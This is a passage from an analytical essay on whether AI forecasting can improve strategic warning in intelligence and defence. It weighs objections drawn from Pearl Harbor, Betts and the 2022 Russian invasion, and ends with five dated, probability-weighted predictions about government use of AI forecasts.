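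His last group of objections concerns people. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. No forecast helps a closed-minded leader, and a future AI with a persuasive point of view could also fail to foresee an event.

Most of this is right, but it is an argument against a claim that few careful advocates make. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), Brenner himself accepts that AI will improve short-term political forecasting, and he wants governments to adopt it quickly. The best reply is that a warning can be useful without being exact. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare this to tracking the tinder and kindling for a forest fire without knowing when someone will strike the match. If a government learns that the risk of attack this month has risen from 2% to 15%, it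 can disperse its aircraft and cancel leave without knowing the date. Elazar took precautions of this kind when the official estimate of the risk was much lower, though they were far from enough.

Several of Brenner's examples are also failures by human analysts and officers, so they don't show that AI would do worse. In 1941, officers could refuse to play a war game, but a junior analyst with an AI system can now run an unwelcome scenario overnight without asking any officers.

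Brenner's argument is strongest on the people who read forecasts. Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) blamed the major failures of warning mainly on leaders' psychology rather than on analysts who missed the evidence. In early 2022, American agencies described Russia's plans in detail, but the French and German governments still didn't believe them, partly because of the false intelligence about Iraq two decades earlier. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) warns against planning on the assumption that a clear signal will arrive in time, and a leader who is waiting for certainty won't act on a 15% forecast, whether it comes from an analyst or a machine.

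The historical record doesn't settle how well human warning works. The historian Azar Gat argues that every attempt by a state at strategic surprise in the twentieth century succeeded, a claim that *Strategic Surprise* (Barnea, 2025) summarises and disputes. If he is right, human warning has done so badly that even a modest improvement would be valuable. But such a count can easily miss the cases where warning worked, because planners quietly dropped those attacks when the target was ready.

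### Five predictions

The earlier cases support some specific expectations, but they are too few and too different to yield a formula. The percentages below are rough judgments. If they are well calibrated, their expected Brier score is about 0.18.

1. By 31 December 2028, an official audit, a court record or a named official will have described American intelligence or defence staff using an AI system to estimate the chance of a foreign event, while no American agency will have acknowledged citing such an estimate in finished intelligence (75%). This rests on the internal market, which thousands of people used and very few reports cited. An acknowledged citation by that date would refute it, and so would the lack of any such description.

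2. By 31 December 2029, the US government will have acknowledged a regular AI forecasting service, and the first one will belong to a single agency or military command rather than to ODNI (60%). ICEWS won a regular budget once it had a military user, while the market that served every agency lost its funding. A service that ODNI launched first would refute the prediction, as would the absence of any service.

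3. By 31 December 2028, neither the American nor the British government will have published accuracy scores for AI forecasts on at least 100 of its own agencies' questions (90%). The model here is Cosmic Bazaar, which has never published a score. A single such publication would refute it, and the Canadian record shows that one is possible.

4. By 31 December 2029, an official inquiry or a named senior official will have blamed a military alert, deployment or interception at least partly on a mistaken AI output, in a case other than the Chinese ship (50%). The ship report is the precedent, though it rests on anonymous sources. The prediction fails if the date passes without such a finding.

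5. By 31 December 2029, no head of government and no official inquiry will have publicly credited an AI system's probability with changing a decision to use or withhold force (85%). This rests on the CIA's warning before the Soviet coup of 1991, which reached President Bush but isn't known to have changed a decision. One credible public statement to the contrary, about an AI forecast, would refute this.
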